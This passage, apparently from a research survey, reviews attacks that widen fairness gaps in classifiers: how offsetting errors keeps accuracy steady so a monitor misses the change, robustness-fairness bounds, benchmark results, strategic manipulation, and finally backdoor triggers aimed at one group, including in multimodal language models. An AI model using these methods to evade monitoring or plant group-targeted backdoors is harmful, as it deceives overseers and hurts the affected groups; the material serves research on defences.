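The 10 rejections in B lower accuracy by 2.5 points, which a monitor might detect. The 10 approvals in A widen the gap by half and bring accuracy back to 80%. Every other figure that pools the two groups also returns to its starting value. As before, the lender approves 170 people, 120 of whom are qualified.

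In practice, a lender would find this attack harder to notice than the table suggests, because the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It sees defaults only among the people it approved, and those remain at 50 out of 170. Splitting the defaults by group could even mislead the lender. Rejecting good applicants in B raises the default rate among B's approved applicants from 43% to 50%, which could look like a reason to lend less to B.

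Monitoring overall accuracy can miss much larger gaps. Suppose the attacker gets all 40 of B's correctly approved applicants rejected, and offsets those errors by correcting 20 wrongful rejections in A and 20 wrongful approvals in B. The TPR is then 1 for A and 0 for B, but accuracy is still 80%. The number of approvals falls from 170 to 130, so monitoring that number would reveal the change. The attacker can hide new errors only by correcting old ones, so more errors can be hidden in an inaccurate classifier than in an accurate one, and none can be hidden in a perfect one, because every reversed decision lowers its accuracy.

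Robustness tests that search only for wrong predictions can also miss unfair ones. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *RobustFair* for individual fairness, which compares a person with hypothetical counterparts who differ only in characteristics such as sex or race. They call a prediction "true biased" if it is correct for the person but differs for a counterpart, so an accuracy test doesn't flag it. Their search, which looks for changes that affect a person and a counterpart differently, found 2.2 to 7.8 times as many biased cases as existing testing methods. These counts don't measure gaps between groups' error rates, and the true labels of the altered cases are estimates.

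### Does resistance to one attack carry over to the other?

In the four cells where the attacks agree, a classifier that resists one resists the other, because the altered inputs are identical. In the four where they conflict, Chai and Wang compare each person with a counterpart in the other group who has the same true label and received the same decision. The attacks always agree on the counterpart. If the two people are similar, the classifier's resistance for the counterpart should be some evidence of its resistance for the first person.

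The comparison rests on a smoothness assumption. For some constant K and any two inputs x and x′,

‖ ∇f(x) − ∇f(x′) ‖ ≤ K · d(x, x′)

where d is the ordinary straight-line distance between the inputs. The slope of the score may change from one applicant to the next, but only in proportion to how far apart they are. One PGD step moves each of the n features by α, which changes the score by about α times the sum of the absolute slopes. Under the assumption, those sums differ between two people by at most √n · K · d. Their scores therefore change by amounts that differ by at most α · √n · K · d per step, and both theorems add this up over the steps of the attack.

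The theorem that runs from fairness to accuracy is the simpler one. Let i be a correctly approved applicant in A and j a correctly approved applicant in B. Write F(i) for the total change in i's score under an accuracy attack, and ξ(j) for the change in j's score under a parity attack. Then

F(i) ≤ ξ(j) + α · √n · K · Σₜ dₜ(i, j)

where dₜ is the distance between the two altered applications at step t. This holds for every such j, so the best bound comes from whichever j makes the right-hand side smallest. A matching bound covers B's correctly rejected applicants by comparing them with A's. Chai and Wang leave out A's false negatives and B's false positives here, since an accuracy attack only pushes those decisions further in the direction in which they are already wrong.

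The theorem that runs from accuracy to fairness covers exactly those omitted cells, where a parity attack corrects errors. Now let i and j be wrongly rejected applicants in A and B. Write D for the change in a person's loss under a parity attack, fₜ for a score at step t, and δₜ(j) for the change in j's score during that step of an accuracy attack. Then

| D(i) − D(j) | ≤ Σₜ [ α · √n · K · dₜ(i, j) / fₜ(i) + δₜ(j) · | 1/fₜ(i) − 1/fₜ(j) | ]

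The preprint's derivation supports this form, but the printed theorem has an extra factor of α on the second term. The left-hand side is the difference between two people's changes in loss, so the theorem doesn't directly limit how much the attack can change i's loss. Adding D(j) to both sides gives that limit. The two attacks are the same for j, so D(j) is small if the classifier resists accuracy attacks there. Chai and Wang also take the minimum of the right-hand side over all j while leaving a particular j on the left, which isn't valid in general but is valid once D(j) is on the right. They give a similar bound for B's wrongly approved applicants.

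### How tight the bounds are

The bound on accuracy attacks can be useful when there are few features and i and j are closely matched. For the linear classifier z = x₁ − 2x₂, K is about 0.48. Suppose i and j are 0.5 apart, and the attack takes 10 steps of 0.01. Both applicants move in the same direction, so they stay 0.5 apart and the distance term sums to about 0.034 over the 10 steps. If the attack lowers j's score by 0.075, the bound on the fall in i's score is about 0.11. The true maximum fall for this classifier and budget is about 0.075.

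With many features, the same formula can give a bound that is true but rules nothing out. If there are 10,000 features, K and the steps are unchanged, and the two people differ by 0.1 on each feature, then the distance between them is 10. The distance term is then about 48, but the score can't change by more than 1.

The guarantee is also uneven across people because it depends on distance. An applicant in A gets a useful bound only if someone in B has a similar record, the same true label and the same decision. Where the groups differ in occupation, neighbourhood or credit history, many people may have no close counterpart. A small group also provides fewer possible matches. If the classifier uses the protected characteristic as a feature, the distance can never be zero. The bound on parity attacks has a further weakness because it divides the distance term by the applicant's score. A score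 of 0.05 makes that term 20 times larger.

The proofs also replace the score with a linear approximation at each step and drop the remainder, so the results are approximate. Under the smoothness assumption, the remainder can be as large as ½ · K · α² · n per step, which is again large when there are many features. Many neural networks also violate this assumption. Rectified linear units, a very common component, make the slope jump at certain points, so no finite K exists.

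Chai and Wang argue that adversarial training against accuracy attacks reduces δ and so tightens the upper bound on parity attacks. But a lower upper bound doesn't prove that the bounded quantity has fallen, and retraining can also change K, the scores and the attacks' paths. In their 2025 abstract, Chai and colleagues state that robustness to one kind of attack enhances robustness to the other. In their lay summary, they say more cautiously that techniques for keeping models accurate under altered data "can also help" to keep them fair, which is closer to what the preprint's theorems support.

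### Resistance and fairness on unaltered data

Both theorems limit how far an attack can move a classifier from where it started, and the starting point may already be unfair. Another inequality in the preprint separates the two. With the gap measured in average scores,

parity gap under attack ≤ parity gap before the attack + average score change in A + average score change in B

Greater resistance to attack shrinks the last two terms but does not change the first. For example, a lender that approved everyone in group A and no one in group B, using a group field that no attacker could alter, would resist every attack but still have a TPR gap of 100 points.

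Rivas and Frank observed this separation on the Adult dataset. Adversarial training reduced how much the attack widened the parity gap, from 4.91 points to 0.70 for logistic regression and from 5.58 to 0.58 for the neural network. On unaltered records, the gap fell by only about half a point for logistic regression, to 18.48, and about a third of a point for the neural network, to 18.30. Logistic regression's TPR gap on unaltered records was larger after adversarial training, at 17.32 points compared with 12.21, but the size of that increase is uncertain because there were only three runs and the standard deviations were above 4 points.

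## Benchmark experiments on altered test inputs

Chai and Wang tested their parity attack on four public datasets. For each, they trained a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, then altered the test inputs and recorded how accuracy, the parity gap and the equalized-odds gap changed as the budget grew. Few other experiments attack group error rates at test time, so much of the evidence comes from this one study.

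### Fairness attacks on four datasets

| Dataset | Records | What the network predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 65,123 | whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | Black and white people |
| COMPAS | 6,150 | whether a defendant reoffends within two years | Black and white defendants |
| German Credit | 1,000 | whether a borrower is high-risk | men and women |
| CelebA | 202,599 | the gender of the person in a photograph | younger and older people |

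The record counts are the preprint's. The one for Adult is odd, because the standard release of that dataset has 48,842 records.

On all four datasets, the demographic-parity and equalized-odds gaps both rose sharply in networks with ordinary training. Every attack targeted demographic parity, so the rise in the equalized-odds gap was a by-product. In theory, a partial attack on parity can either widen or narrow the equalized-odds gap, but in these tests the gap widened. Chai and Wang present these results as graphs. Their tables cover only adversarially trained models and give no spread across repeated runs. That spread could be large for German Credit. If a test set contained 20 high-risk women, reversing one decision would change their TPR by 5 percentage points.

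The budgets are hard to compare across datasets because Chai and Wang do not state how they scaled the features or which features the attack could change. Their tables cover test budgets up to 0.5. For adversarial training, they used the largest budget at which training still converged, which ranged from 0.005 on COMPAS to 0.2 on Adult.

The paper gives exact figures for only one result on an undefended model, a rise in the CelebA TPR gap from 0.03 to 0.86 at a budget of 0.1. A gap that large means the lower rate is at most 0.14, so the network missed at least 86% of the positive cases in one age group. The result shows how far apart an attacker can push two groups' error rates, but the task has no obvious victim, because a positive case is just a person of whichever gender the data codes as 1 and the prediction doesn't decide anything like a loan.

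In the 2025 version, Chai and colleagues describe the perturbations they study as imperceptible, but those in the CelebA experiment may not be. Chai and Wang don't state whether the network's input was pixels, features computed from the pixels, or the yes-or-no labels that come with each photograph. If it was pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 meant each pixel could change by up to a tenth of its range, about three times the 8/255 common in image research.

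Chai and Wang call the group with the higher average score "advantaged" and assume that a positive label is good for the person who gets it. In two of the datasets, a positive label seems to be bad for that person. Their tables suggest that it means reoffending in COMPAS and high risk in German Credit. In the tabulated models, the attack raised the scores of Black defendants and of women, so the "advantaged" group was the one it made look more likely to reoffend or less creditworthy.

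### Models that were fair before the attack

Chai and Wang also attacked three networks that they had corrected for fairness but had not trained adversarially. They trained the first on labels adjusted for bias and the second with a limit on the equalized-odds gap in average scores. For the third, they chose a separate decision threshold for each group after training. All three networks lost their fairness under attack much as the uncorrected one did, and Chai and Wang conclude that the corrections did not improve robustness.

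Using separate thresholds does not change the score, and the parity attack follows the score's gradient. The attacker therefore produces the same altered inputs as before, and the thresholds affect only how many of the altered scores fall on each side of them.

A limit on average scores does change the network, but it leaves a weakness. Suppose all the qualified applicants in group A score 0.7, while half of those in group B score 0.5 and the other half 0.9. The averages are equal, and a lender with a threshold of 0.5 approves everyone. If every score then falls by 0.1, A's qualified applicants still get their loans, but half of B's are turned away. This uniform drop raises the TPR gap from 0 to 50 points.

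These experiments test one correction of each kind, all on the same type of network. Another correction might withstand altered inputs better, for instance one that also kept the scores of people in both groups away from the threshold.

### An attack that ignores group

Rivas and Frank tested an attacker who targets only accuracy, so any change in a fairness gap is a side effect. They used the 45,222 complete records in the Adult dataset and compared men with women. Their models were a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units.

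They used the sex field to measure gaps but kept it out of the models' inputs. A model can still treat men and women differently, because other fields, such as occupation and marital status, are correlated with sex. *Towards Fair and Robust Classification* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also found that leaving out the protected characteristic did not eliminate unequal rates of positive decisions.

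Rivas and Frank ran the experiment three times with different random seeds. Each run split the data differently, with 9,045 records for testing, and used different starting weights. The attack took ten PGD steps from one random starting point. It could change six of the model's 102 inputs, and it kept each value within the range found in the training data.

The table gives the average gaps for the undefended models, in percentage points. Men have the higher rate in every cell.

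| Budget (standard deviations) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: parity gap | 18.95 | 20.05 | 22.04 | 23.85 |
| Logistic regression: TPR gap | 12.21 | 11.80 | 14.09 | 13.98 |
| Logistic regression: FPR gap | 8.2 | 11.3 | 15.5 | 20.1 |
| Neural network: parity gap | 18.64 | 20.59 | 23.14 | 24.22 |
| Neural network: TPR gap | 7.99 | 8.08 | 7.50 | 6.42 |
| Neural network: FPR gap | 7.7 | 12.3 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

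The parity and TPR gaps are Rivas and Frank's own figures. The FPR gaps follow from their other results. For logistic regression, they report each group's TPR and balanced accuracy, and

FPR = 1 + TPR − 2 × balanced accuracy

The neural network's gaps in false positive rate can be calculated from each group's acceptance rate, true positive rate and base rate. The logistic regression results imply base rates of about 31% for men and 11% for women.

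The parity gap grew in every run. The TPR gap rose slightly for logistic regression and fell slightly for the neural network, but neither changed steadily as the attack got stronger. These changes were much smaller than the differences between runs. Under the strongest attack, the neural network's TPR gap was 3.15, 12.26 and 3.85 points in the three runs. Most of this spread comes from women's TPR, which depends on the small number of women in the data who earn over $50,000. An attack that ignores group therefore doesn't reliably widen the equal-opportunity gap, at least in this dataset.

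Equalized odds fared much worse. The FPR gap more than doubled in logistic regression and almost tripled in the neural network. In logistic regression, men's FPR rose from 10.0% to 26.6% and women's from 1.8% to 6.6%. The gap is measured in percentage points, so it widened even though women's rate grew by a larger factor. The sum of the TPR and FPR gaps rose from about 20 points to 34 in logistic regression, and from about 16 to 29 in the neural network.

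Much of this change does not show up in the parity gap. In logistic regression, the wider FPR gap added about 8 points to the parity gap, but a decrease in the base-rate term offset nearly 4 of them.

A strong enough accuracy attack would close the equalized-odds gap again. Chai and Wang ran one against an ordinarily trained network on Adult, and the gap was zero once accuracy had reached its minimum, which matches the calculation for complete attacks. Rivas and Frank's attack stops well short of that point, and logistic regression still classifies nearly three-quarters of lower-earning men correctly. A test at a single budget can't show whether the gap is still widening or already closing.

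The two experiments differ in their data, models and units of budget, and Rivas and Frank's attack could alter only six inputs. The gap between the 83-point rise on CelebA and these smaller changes therefore doesn't measure how much an attacker gains by targeting fairness. A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same model with the same budget.

### Small changes to a person's record

A budget in standard deviations can allow larger changes to personal data than it appears to. In Adult, the standard deviation is about 13 years for age and about 12 hours for the working week. A budget of 0.3 lets the attacker make a person four years older, lengthen their week by three and a half hours and add more than $2,000 to their capital gains, all at once. Most people in Adult have no capital gains, so the $2,000 might attract more attention than the extra hours. Another of the six fields is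 a weight that statisticians use to scale the survey up to the whole population, rather than a fact about the person, and a real lender would not have it.

Altered fields can also contradict unaltered ones. The Adult dataset records education twice, as a category and as a number, and Rivas and Frank note that their attack can change the number without changing the category. A simple consistency check would catch some of these records.

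Which fields an attacker can change depends on the method of attack. Applicants can't change their age, but they can lie about it, and someone who has broken into the lender's database can edit it like any other field. A genuine change, unlike a false entry, may also alter the true label. A person who starts working longer hours may come to earn over $50,000, and a classifier that then predicts a high income is correct. The experiments assume that the true label stays fixed, which suits forgery and tampering better than genuine changes in someone's life.

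Researchers have developed more realistic attacks for this kind of data. Rivas and Frank cite Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), who account for the attacker's costs and gains from a change. They also cite two 2024 papers by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, one on attacks that obey constraints on the data and one on a benchmark for testing models against such attacks. Rivas and Frank say a realistic attack has to account for the cost of changing each field, use only valid categories, leave unchangeable fields alone and preserve the relations among fields. In their own study, they used a cruder rule, freezing every categorical field, to keep the attack the same across the training methods they compared.

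A budget per input is poorly suited to categorical data. Models usually represent marital status as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the right category. With a budget of 0.2, an attacker who could change these entries could make a single person 80% single and 20% married, which is not a valid status, but could not make the more obvious change of falsely reporting the person as married. Chai and Wang do not state how they handled such fields in Adult, COMPAS and German Credit.

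Requiring plausible records can only lower the largest gap possible within a given budget, because it takes options away from the attacker. The benchmark attacks lack this requirement, so they may overstate the gap an attacker could cause within that budget. But a real fraudster need not stay within the budget, and could enter any figure in a field that nobody checks. The benchmark results are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an attacker could do to a working lender.

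### Attackers who know or control less

In both studies, the attacker has white-box access, knows the group or true label the attack requires, and alters every test input. Neither study tests an attacker who can only submit inputs and see the classifier's predictions, or one who controls only some of the inputs.

The effect of partial control is easy to estimate if the attacker's share is a random sample of the cases. Each group's TPR is then a weighted average of its rates with and without the attack. If the same group was ahead before and after the attack on CelebA, and the attacker controls a share s of the inputs, then on average

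TPR gap = 0.03 + 0.83 × s

If the attacker altered 10% of the inputs, the gap would be about 0.11. At 1%, it would be about 0.04, which is hard to distinguish from the starting value. An attacker who could choose which cases to alter would widen the gap more by skipping people whose decisions can't be reversed within the budget.

Partial control is also closer to the motives that researchers describe. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the attacker wants particular defendants to get low risk scores. Chai and Wang suggest that some attackers might want to discredit a model and others might profit from decisions biased against certain groups. Discrediting a model could require control over many inputs, to create a gap large enough for an auditor to find, while someone who profits from biased decisions might need to control only a few.

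Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, studied an attacker who can only send queries to a model. Their software starts with random changes to an image, such as shifts in the brightness, colour or shape of particular regions. It sends the altered images to the classifier, keeps the changes that make the classifier respond most differently to two kinds of image, and combines and mutates them over many rounds. They turned a production-grade filter for sexually explicit images into one that classifies faces by demographic group. They call the method a backdoor, although the attacker plants nothing during training and exploits a bias the filter already has.

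Cerreta and Costa wanted to extract information about group, not to make the filter's errors unequal, so this was not an attack on equalized odds. But it shows that an attacker without gradients can find a change that shifts a working filter's output differently for different groups. If the faces come from harmless photographs, any that the change pushed over the filter's threshold would be false positives, and these would be more common in one group. Finding out whether enough would cross the threshold to create a large FPR gap would require counting the filter's decisions.

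An attacker may not need a different change for each person. *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals* (2024) describes an attack that applies the same change to people with similar records, and reports that it can affect them unequally. The paper's fairness criterion concerns similar individuals rather than groups' error rates, but the weakness is the same as in the invented example above, where changing everyone's input by the same amount harmed only those near the threshold. Someone who controlled a single step in a data pipeline, such as unit conversion, could make this kind of change without knowing anyone's group.

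There is also evidence that changes designed to affect group disparities can transfer to models the attacker can't inspect. Wang and colleagues designed perturbations to make decisions fairer, and found that they still worked on commercial systems whose parameters they couldn't access. Those perturbations hid gender from the classifier, which is a different task from driving two groups' error rates apart, so the result doesn't prove that a hostile version would transfer equally well.

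## Measurements of how easily each group's decisions can be changed

With the same perturbation budget, an attacker can change more decisions in a group with more people near the decision threshold. One group may happen to have more people near the threshold in the data, and some training methods meant to make a classifier fairer can increase the difference. A similar imbalance arises when people alter their own records to get a better decision and one group can make larger changes than another.

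### Distance to the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's decision switches. An input's distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that reverses the decision:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that x + δ receives a different decision from x

The smallest change that reverses a decision depends on how the size of a change is measured. For example, suppose a linear classifier computes z = x₁ − 2x₂, with its decision boundary at z = 0, and an applicant has z = 0.2. If the attacker can change each feature by up to the same amount, changing both by 0.2/3, or about 0.067, is enough to reach the boundary. The straight-line distance to the boundary is 0.2/√5, or about 0.089.

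An attack can reverse a decision only if its budget is at least this distance. Under the strongest possible accuracy attack, a group's TPR is therefore the share of its qualified applicants whom the lender approves and who are more than ε from the boundary. This is why the accuracy attack in the earlier lending example lowered group B's TPR more than group A's.

An attacker can also make a classifier less fair by correcting some of its errors, so to predict the damage, an auditor would need separate distances for each combination of group, true label and decision.

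### Robustness bias

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, made an early case for comparing these distances across groups. They define "robustness bias" as a situation in which the members of one group are significantly closer to the boundary than everyone else, or significantly farther from it. For a group P and a budget τ, they measure it as

RB(P, τ) = | Pr(d > τ | in P, correct decision) − Pr(d > τ | not in P, correct decision) |

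In one example, two classifiers both label every point correctly. An attacker with a given budget can reverse the first classifier's decisions on 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other. With the same budget, the attacker can reverse the second classifier's decisions on 30% of each subgroup. An audit of the original decisions would find no difference between the two classifiers.

Nanda and colleagues calculated distances to the decision boundary exactly for logistic regression. A deep network's boundary is too irregular to do this, so they estimated upper and lower limits. For the upper limit, they used DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, attacks that search for small changes. Any successful attack gives an upper limit because the smallest change that works can't be larger than one that worked. For the lower limit, they used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy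 copies of an input and calculates a radius within which the averaged decision will very probably stay the same. That radius applies to the averaged classifier, so it isn't strictly a lower limit for the original network.

Two of their five datasets, UTKFace (23,708 images in the version they used) and Adience (17,452), contain photographs of faces, which the classifiers sorted into age groups. On UTKFace, photographs of Black people tended to be closer to the decision boundary in every network they trained, and photographs of Asian people tended to be farther away. On Adience, they found little difference between men and women. They present the sizes of the group differences as curves and heat maps. In one pair of photographs they show, a change of 0.5 in straight-line distance altered the predicted age group of a Black woman but not that of a white man.

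Some of the difference in the heat maps may come from accuracy rather than distance from the decision boundary. The summary score behind them gives zero robustness to people the network misclassified from the start. If a network classified 60% of one group correctly and 70% of everyone else, the group would score 14% lower even if the correctly classified people in both were equally far from the boundary. On UTKFace, the networks classified only 66% to 71% of test photographs correctly overall.

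The estimates are also imprecise. Nanda and colleagues checked them against exact calculations in 151 comparisons, each between one category and the rest of its dataset. Each attack correctly identified which of the two was closer to the boundary in 125 comparisons (83%), and smoothing did in 101 (67%). Guessing would be right about half the time. Most of the comparisons involved the output classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the methods compare protected groups.

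The data seem to explain part of the pattern, because decisions about the same groups were easier to change in every network. Pre-training also contributes, since networks first trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of images, already showed differences between groups after one pass through the face photographs. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences against one risk affect others, suggests a possible mechanism. Networks tend to memorise rare or atypical training records, and memorised records are closer to the decision boundary. If a small group's records are more often atypical, decisions about its members would be easier to change.

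Nanda and colleagues also added a penalty for unequal distances to the training objective, and it reduced the measured differences between races on UTKFace.

### Training for fairness can shorten the distances

In *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that training a classifier to be fair can make it easier to attack. Their fairness criterion is accuracy parity, which requires every group to have the same overall error rate. It doesn't distinguish false negatives from false positives, so a classifier can satisfy it and still violate equalized odds.

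The proof uses a single feature and a threshold θ. In one group, the feature follows a normal distribution with mean μ₋ and standard deviation 1. In the other, it has a higher mean, μ₊, and a larger standard deviation, K. The 2022 version, *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, also states the assumption that the protected group is the label the classifier predicts, so the true label is negative for everyone in the first group and positive for everyone in the second.

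The most accurate threshold makes more mistakes in the group with the wider spread. To equalise the error rates, the threshold has to move towards the tightly clustered group, to

θ = μ₋ + (μ₊ − μ₋) / (K + 1)

This puts it near more of that group's members. The table shows an invented example with μ₋ = 0, μ₊ = 3 and K = 2, in which the attacker can change the feature by 0.5.

| | Most accurate threshold (1.42) | Fair threshold (1.00) |
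|---|---|---|
| Error rate, clustered group | 7.8% | 15.9% |
| Error rate, spread-out group | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| Gap between the error rates | 13.7 points | 0 |
| Average error rate | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Average error rate under an accuracy attack | 23.7% | 26.8% |
| Largest gap a fairness attack can produce | 26.7 points | 20.3 points |

The accuracy attack adds about 11 points of error at the fair threshold and 9 at the other threshold. Tran and colleagues prove that the fair threshold gives the smallest average distance of any threshold between the two means. In this example the average falls only from 1.78 to 1.75, because the clustered group's average distance drops from 1.49 to 1.17 while the other group's rises from 2.07 to 2.33.

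The last row shows a fairness attack that moves everyone's feature in the same direction, adding errors in one group and correcting them in the other. The attack widens the gap by 20 points at the fair threshold and by 13 at the most accurate one. The fair classifier is easier to change, but its gap starts at zero and is still the smaller one after the attack.

This is compatible with the theorems linking resistance to fairness attacks with resistance to accuracy attacks. Those theorems compare two attacks on the same classifier and don't imply that a classifier with equal error rates on unaltered data will resist either attack. In the table, the fair threshold is less resistant to both.

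The argument depends on the groups having different spreads. If K were 1, the midpoint between the means would be both the most accurate threshold and the fair one. The proof also assumes groups of equal size, a budget of at most half the distance between the means, and a K below a limit that depends on both. With other distributions, a fairness constraint could move the threshold into a sparser region and make attacks harder. Equalized odds can't be tested in this model, because people in different groups never have the same true label.

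### Experiments on fairness training

Tran and colleagues tested the idea on UTKFace, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They trained several kinds of network with a penalty on differences in loss between groups, weighted between 0 and 2. As the weight increased, the differences in error shrank, but the overall error rate rose and the networks became easier to attack. The share of cases that a network classified correctly but an attacker could reverse was up to 9% larger than with ordinary training. They describe this as a relative increase in the 2022 version, so a share of 20% would rise to at most 21.8%.

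These experiments provide less evidence about protected groups than the title suggests. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the groups are the output classes. On UTKFace, the networks predict ethnicity or age band, and the fairness comparison seems to use those same categories. The results are therefore closer to work on class-wise fairness than to a test of equal opportunity, such as a comparison of Black and white applicants with the same true label.

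They also measured distance indirectly. For deep networks, they used the difference between the two highest class probabilities as a stand-in. Scaling down all of a network's scores before converting them to probabilities would shrink this difference without changing the decisions or the distances. The counts of reversed decisions are better evidence because they come from actual attacks.

As a remedy, Tran and colleagues replaced the usual training loss with the ramp loss. For a true label Y of −1 or 1 and a score f(x), it is

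loss = min( 1, max( 0, 1 − Y · f(x) ) )

The usual loss grows without limit as a mistake gets worse. With a log loss, a misclassified case with a score of size 10 counts about 10, compared with 1.3 for a score of size 1. When training tries to equalise the groups' average losses, a few extreme cases in the spread-out group can therefore pull the boundary far towards the other group. The ramp loss instead counts each of these mistakes as 1.

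Networks trained for fairness with the ramp loss made fewer errors than those trained with the usual loss, both on unaltered images and under attack. According to the 2022 version, they were also fairer and more robust in the large majority of the settings tested. But the ramp loss can't fully remove the conflict between fairness and robustness, because the thresholds in the table above already weight every mistake equally and the fair threshold is still easier to attack.

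Tran and colleagues also combined the fairness penalty with adversarial training. A larger training budget made the networks harder to attack at every penalty weight tested, but considerably increased their errors on unaltered photographs.

### People who alter their own features

Someone who opens extra credit lines to raise their credit score also changes a classifier's input, usually with no interest in what happens to other groups. Strategic classification is the study of this behaviour. In the standard model, the lender publishes its rule, and each applicant changes their features if a loan is worth more to them than the change costs. The amount of change an applicant can afford acts like a perturbation budget, and it can differ between groups even when the groups are equally far from the decision boundary.

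In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study a lender that knows how hard it is for applicants to alter their features and sets its threshold accordingly. They assume that the same alteration is at least as hard for group B as for group A, that altering features doesn't make anyone more qualified, and that the lender has to use one rule for everybody. They prove that under these assumptions, even a lender that only wants to avoid mistakes will make mistakes that favour group A, which was already better off. All its false positives are in group A, and all its false negatives are in group B.

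Suppose each group has 100 applicants with true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and everyone with a true score of at least 0.50 is qualified. Members of group A can raise their score by up to 0.20, and members of group B by up to 0.10.

| Published threshold | TPR of A | TPR of B | FPR of A | FPR of B | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 20 points |
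| 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 20 points |
| 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 20 points | 0 |

If nobody altered their score, a threshold of 0.50 would classify everyone correctly. When people alter their scores, no threshold in the table satisfies equalized odds, and the two gaps add up to 20 points at each one. Equal opportunity holds at a threshold of 0.60, where the lender approves every qualified person and also 10 unqualified people from A.

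Thresholds of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 each produce 10 mistakes among the 200 applicants, so a lender that counts all mistakes equally has no reason to prefer one, although they affect group B very differently. Hu and colleagues show that the best choice can depend on how the cost of raising a score changes with each point, when scores are spread evenly, the groups are the same size and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. If each additional point costs more than the last, the lender does best with the highest threshold in the range, and all the mistakes are rejections of qualified applicants in B. If each additional point costs less, the lender does best with the lowest threshold, and all the mistakes are approvals of unqualified applicants in A.

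Paying some of B's costs can reduce the lender's errors and make them less lopsided. But Hu and colleagues found cases in which the lender responds to the subsidy by changing its threshold so that both groups end up worse off.

### The cost of a correct decision

Two groups can have equal true-positive rates even if qualified people in one have to do more to get approved. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure what qualified people have to do as "social burden", the average cost a qualified person would have to incur to get a positive decision.

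In the example above, suppose the cost of changing a score is proportional to the size of the change, and a loan is worth 1. At a threshold of 0.60, the average burden is 0.05 for A's qualified applicants and 0.10 for B's, although the lender approves all of them. At 0.70, the average burdens are 0.20 and 0.40. For some of B's qualified applicants, changing their scores would now cost more than the loan is worth, so they don't do it and the lender rejects them. They are the false negatives in the last row of the table.

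Milli and colleagues prove that the difference in burden never shrinks as the threshold rises if the groups' qualified members have the same features and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. They prove a similar result for groups with equal costs if one group's qualified members tend to have features that make them look less qualified. A lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming therefore tends to widen the difference.

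Milli and colleagues illustrate the second case with 301,536 US credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, and raising the threshold increased the difference in burden. The scores and repayments are real, but they assumed how hard it is to raise a score rather than measuring it.

### Fairness constraints when people respond

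Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) show in *Unfairness Despite Awareness* that a classifier trained for fairness can become less fair than an ordinary one once people alter their inputs in response. They assume that the same alteration uses up the same amount of a person's budget in both groups. For classifiers that apply a threshold to one feature, they prove that the fair classifier becomes less fair than the ordinary one over some range of budgets if and only if its threshold is higher. The result applies to gaps in the TPR, the FPR and the rate of positive decisions, each taken separately.

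The proof relies on the fact that if everyone can raise their feature by 0.15, a published threshold of 0.65 has the same effect as a threshold of 0.50 on people's true features. Under the paper's assumptions, the gap between groups rises to a single peak as the threshold increases and then falls. Suppose the TPR gap peaks at 20 points at a threshold of 0.50 and shrinks by 1 point for every 0.01 the threshold moves in either direction.

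| | Ordinary classifier | Fair classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Published threshold | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| TPR gap if nobody alters their features | 15 points | 5 points |
| Effective threshold after alterations | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| TPR gap after alterations | 10 points | 20 points |

The fair classifier reduced the gap by rejecting members of the advantaged group who were just above the old threshold. Those people are now just below the new one, so they gain the most from a small change. For the TPR and FPR results, the proof also assumes that group membership gives no further information about the true label once the feature is known. Estornell and colleagues tested two fair training methods on several standard datasets, including cases with many features, and found that this reversal was common.

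Equalizing true-positive rates does not necessarily equalize the effort each group needs to change a classifier's decisions. Keswani and Celis (2022) prove in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* that a classifier can select people at the same rate from each group and still require more effort from the disadvantaged group to alter their features. They add a limit on this difference to the training objective, which reduced the effort required of the minority group on credit scores and the Adult census data.

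Their examples also show that altering an input can correct a classifier's mistake. Black activists whose harmless posts trigger automated moderation sometimes change words or post screenshots to avoid removal. Each successful change prevents a false positive, but it takes time that other users don't have to spend. An audit of only the final decisions would not measure that extra time.

*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) gives algorithms that aim to minimize the error of the group with the highest error when some groups can change their inputs more easily than others. In the example with four thresholds, this would mean choosing 0.65, where the lender makes 5 mistakes per 100 applicants in each group. All of A's mistakes are wrongful approvals and all of B's are wrongful rejections, so equalized odds still fails, with a gap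 of 10 percentage points in both the true positive and false positive rates.

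## Experiments with triggers that affect one group

An attacker who can influence training can plant a trigger that causes errors only when the input comes from or concerns one group, even if that group isn't already close to the decision boundary. *Un-Fair Trojan* described an early attack of this kind in 2022, for systems in which many participants jointly train one model. Researchers later planted triggers in text classifiers, image classifiers and multimodal language models, which answer questions about images.

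### The training objective

Write x⊕τ for an input with the trigger added, y for its true label and y* for the label the attacker wants. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, give a training loss that is essentially the sum of three averages:

- ℓ( f(x), y ) over all ordinary inputs
- ℓ( f(x⊕τ), y* ) over the target group's inputs with the trigger
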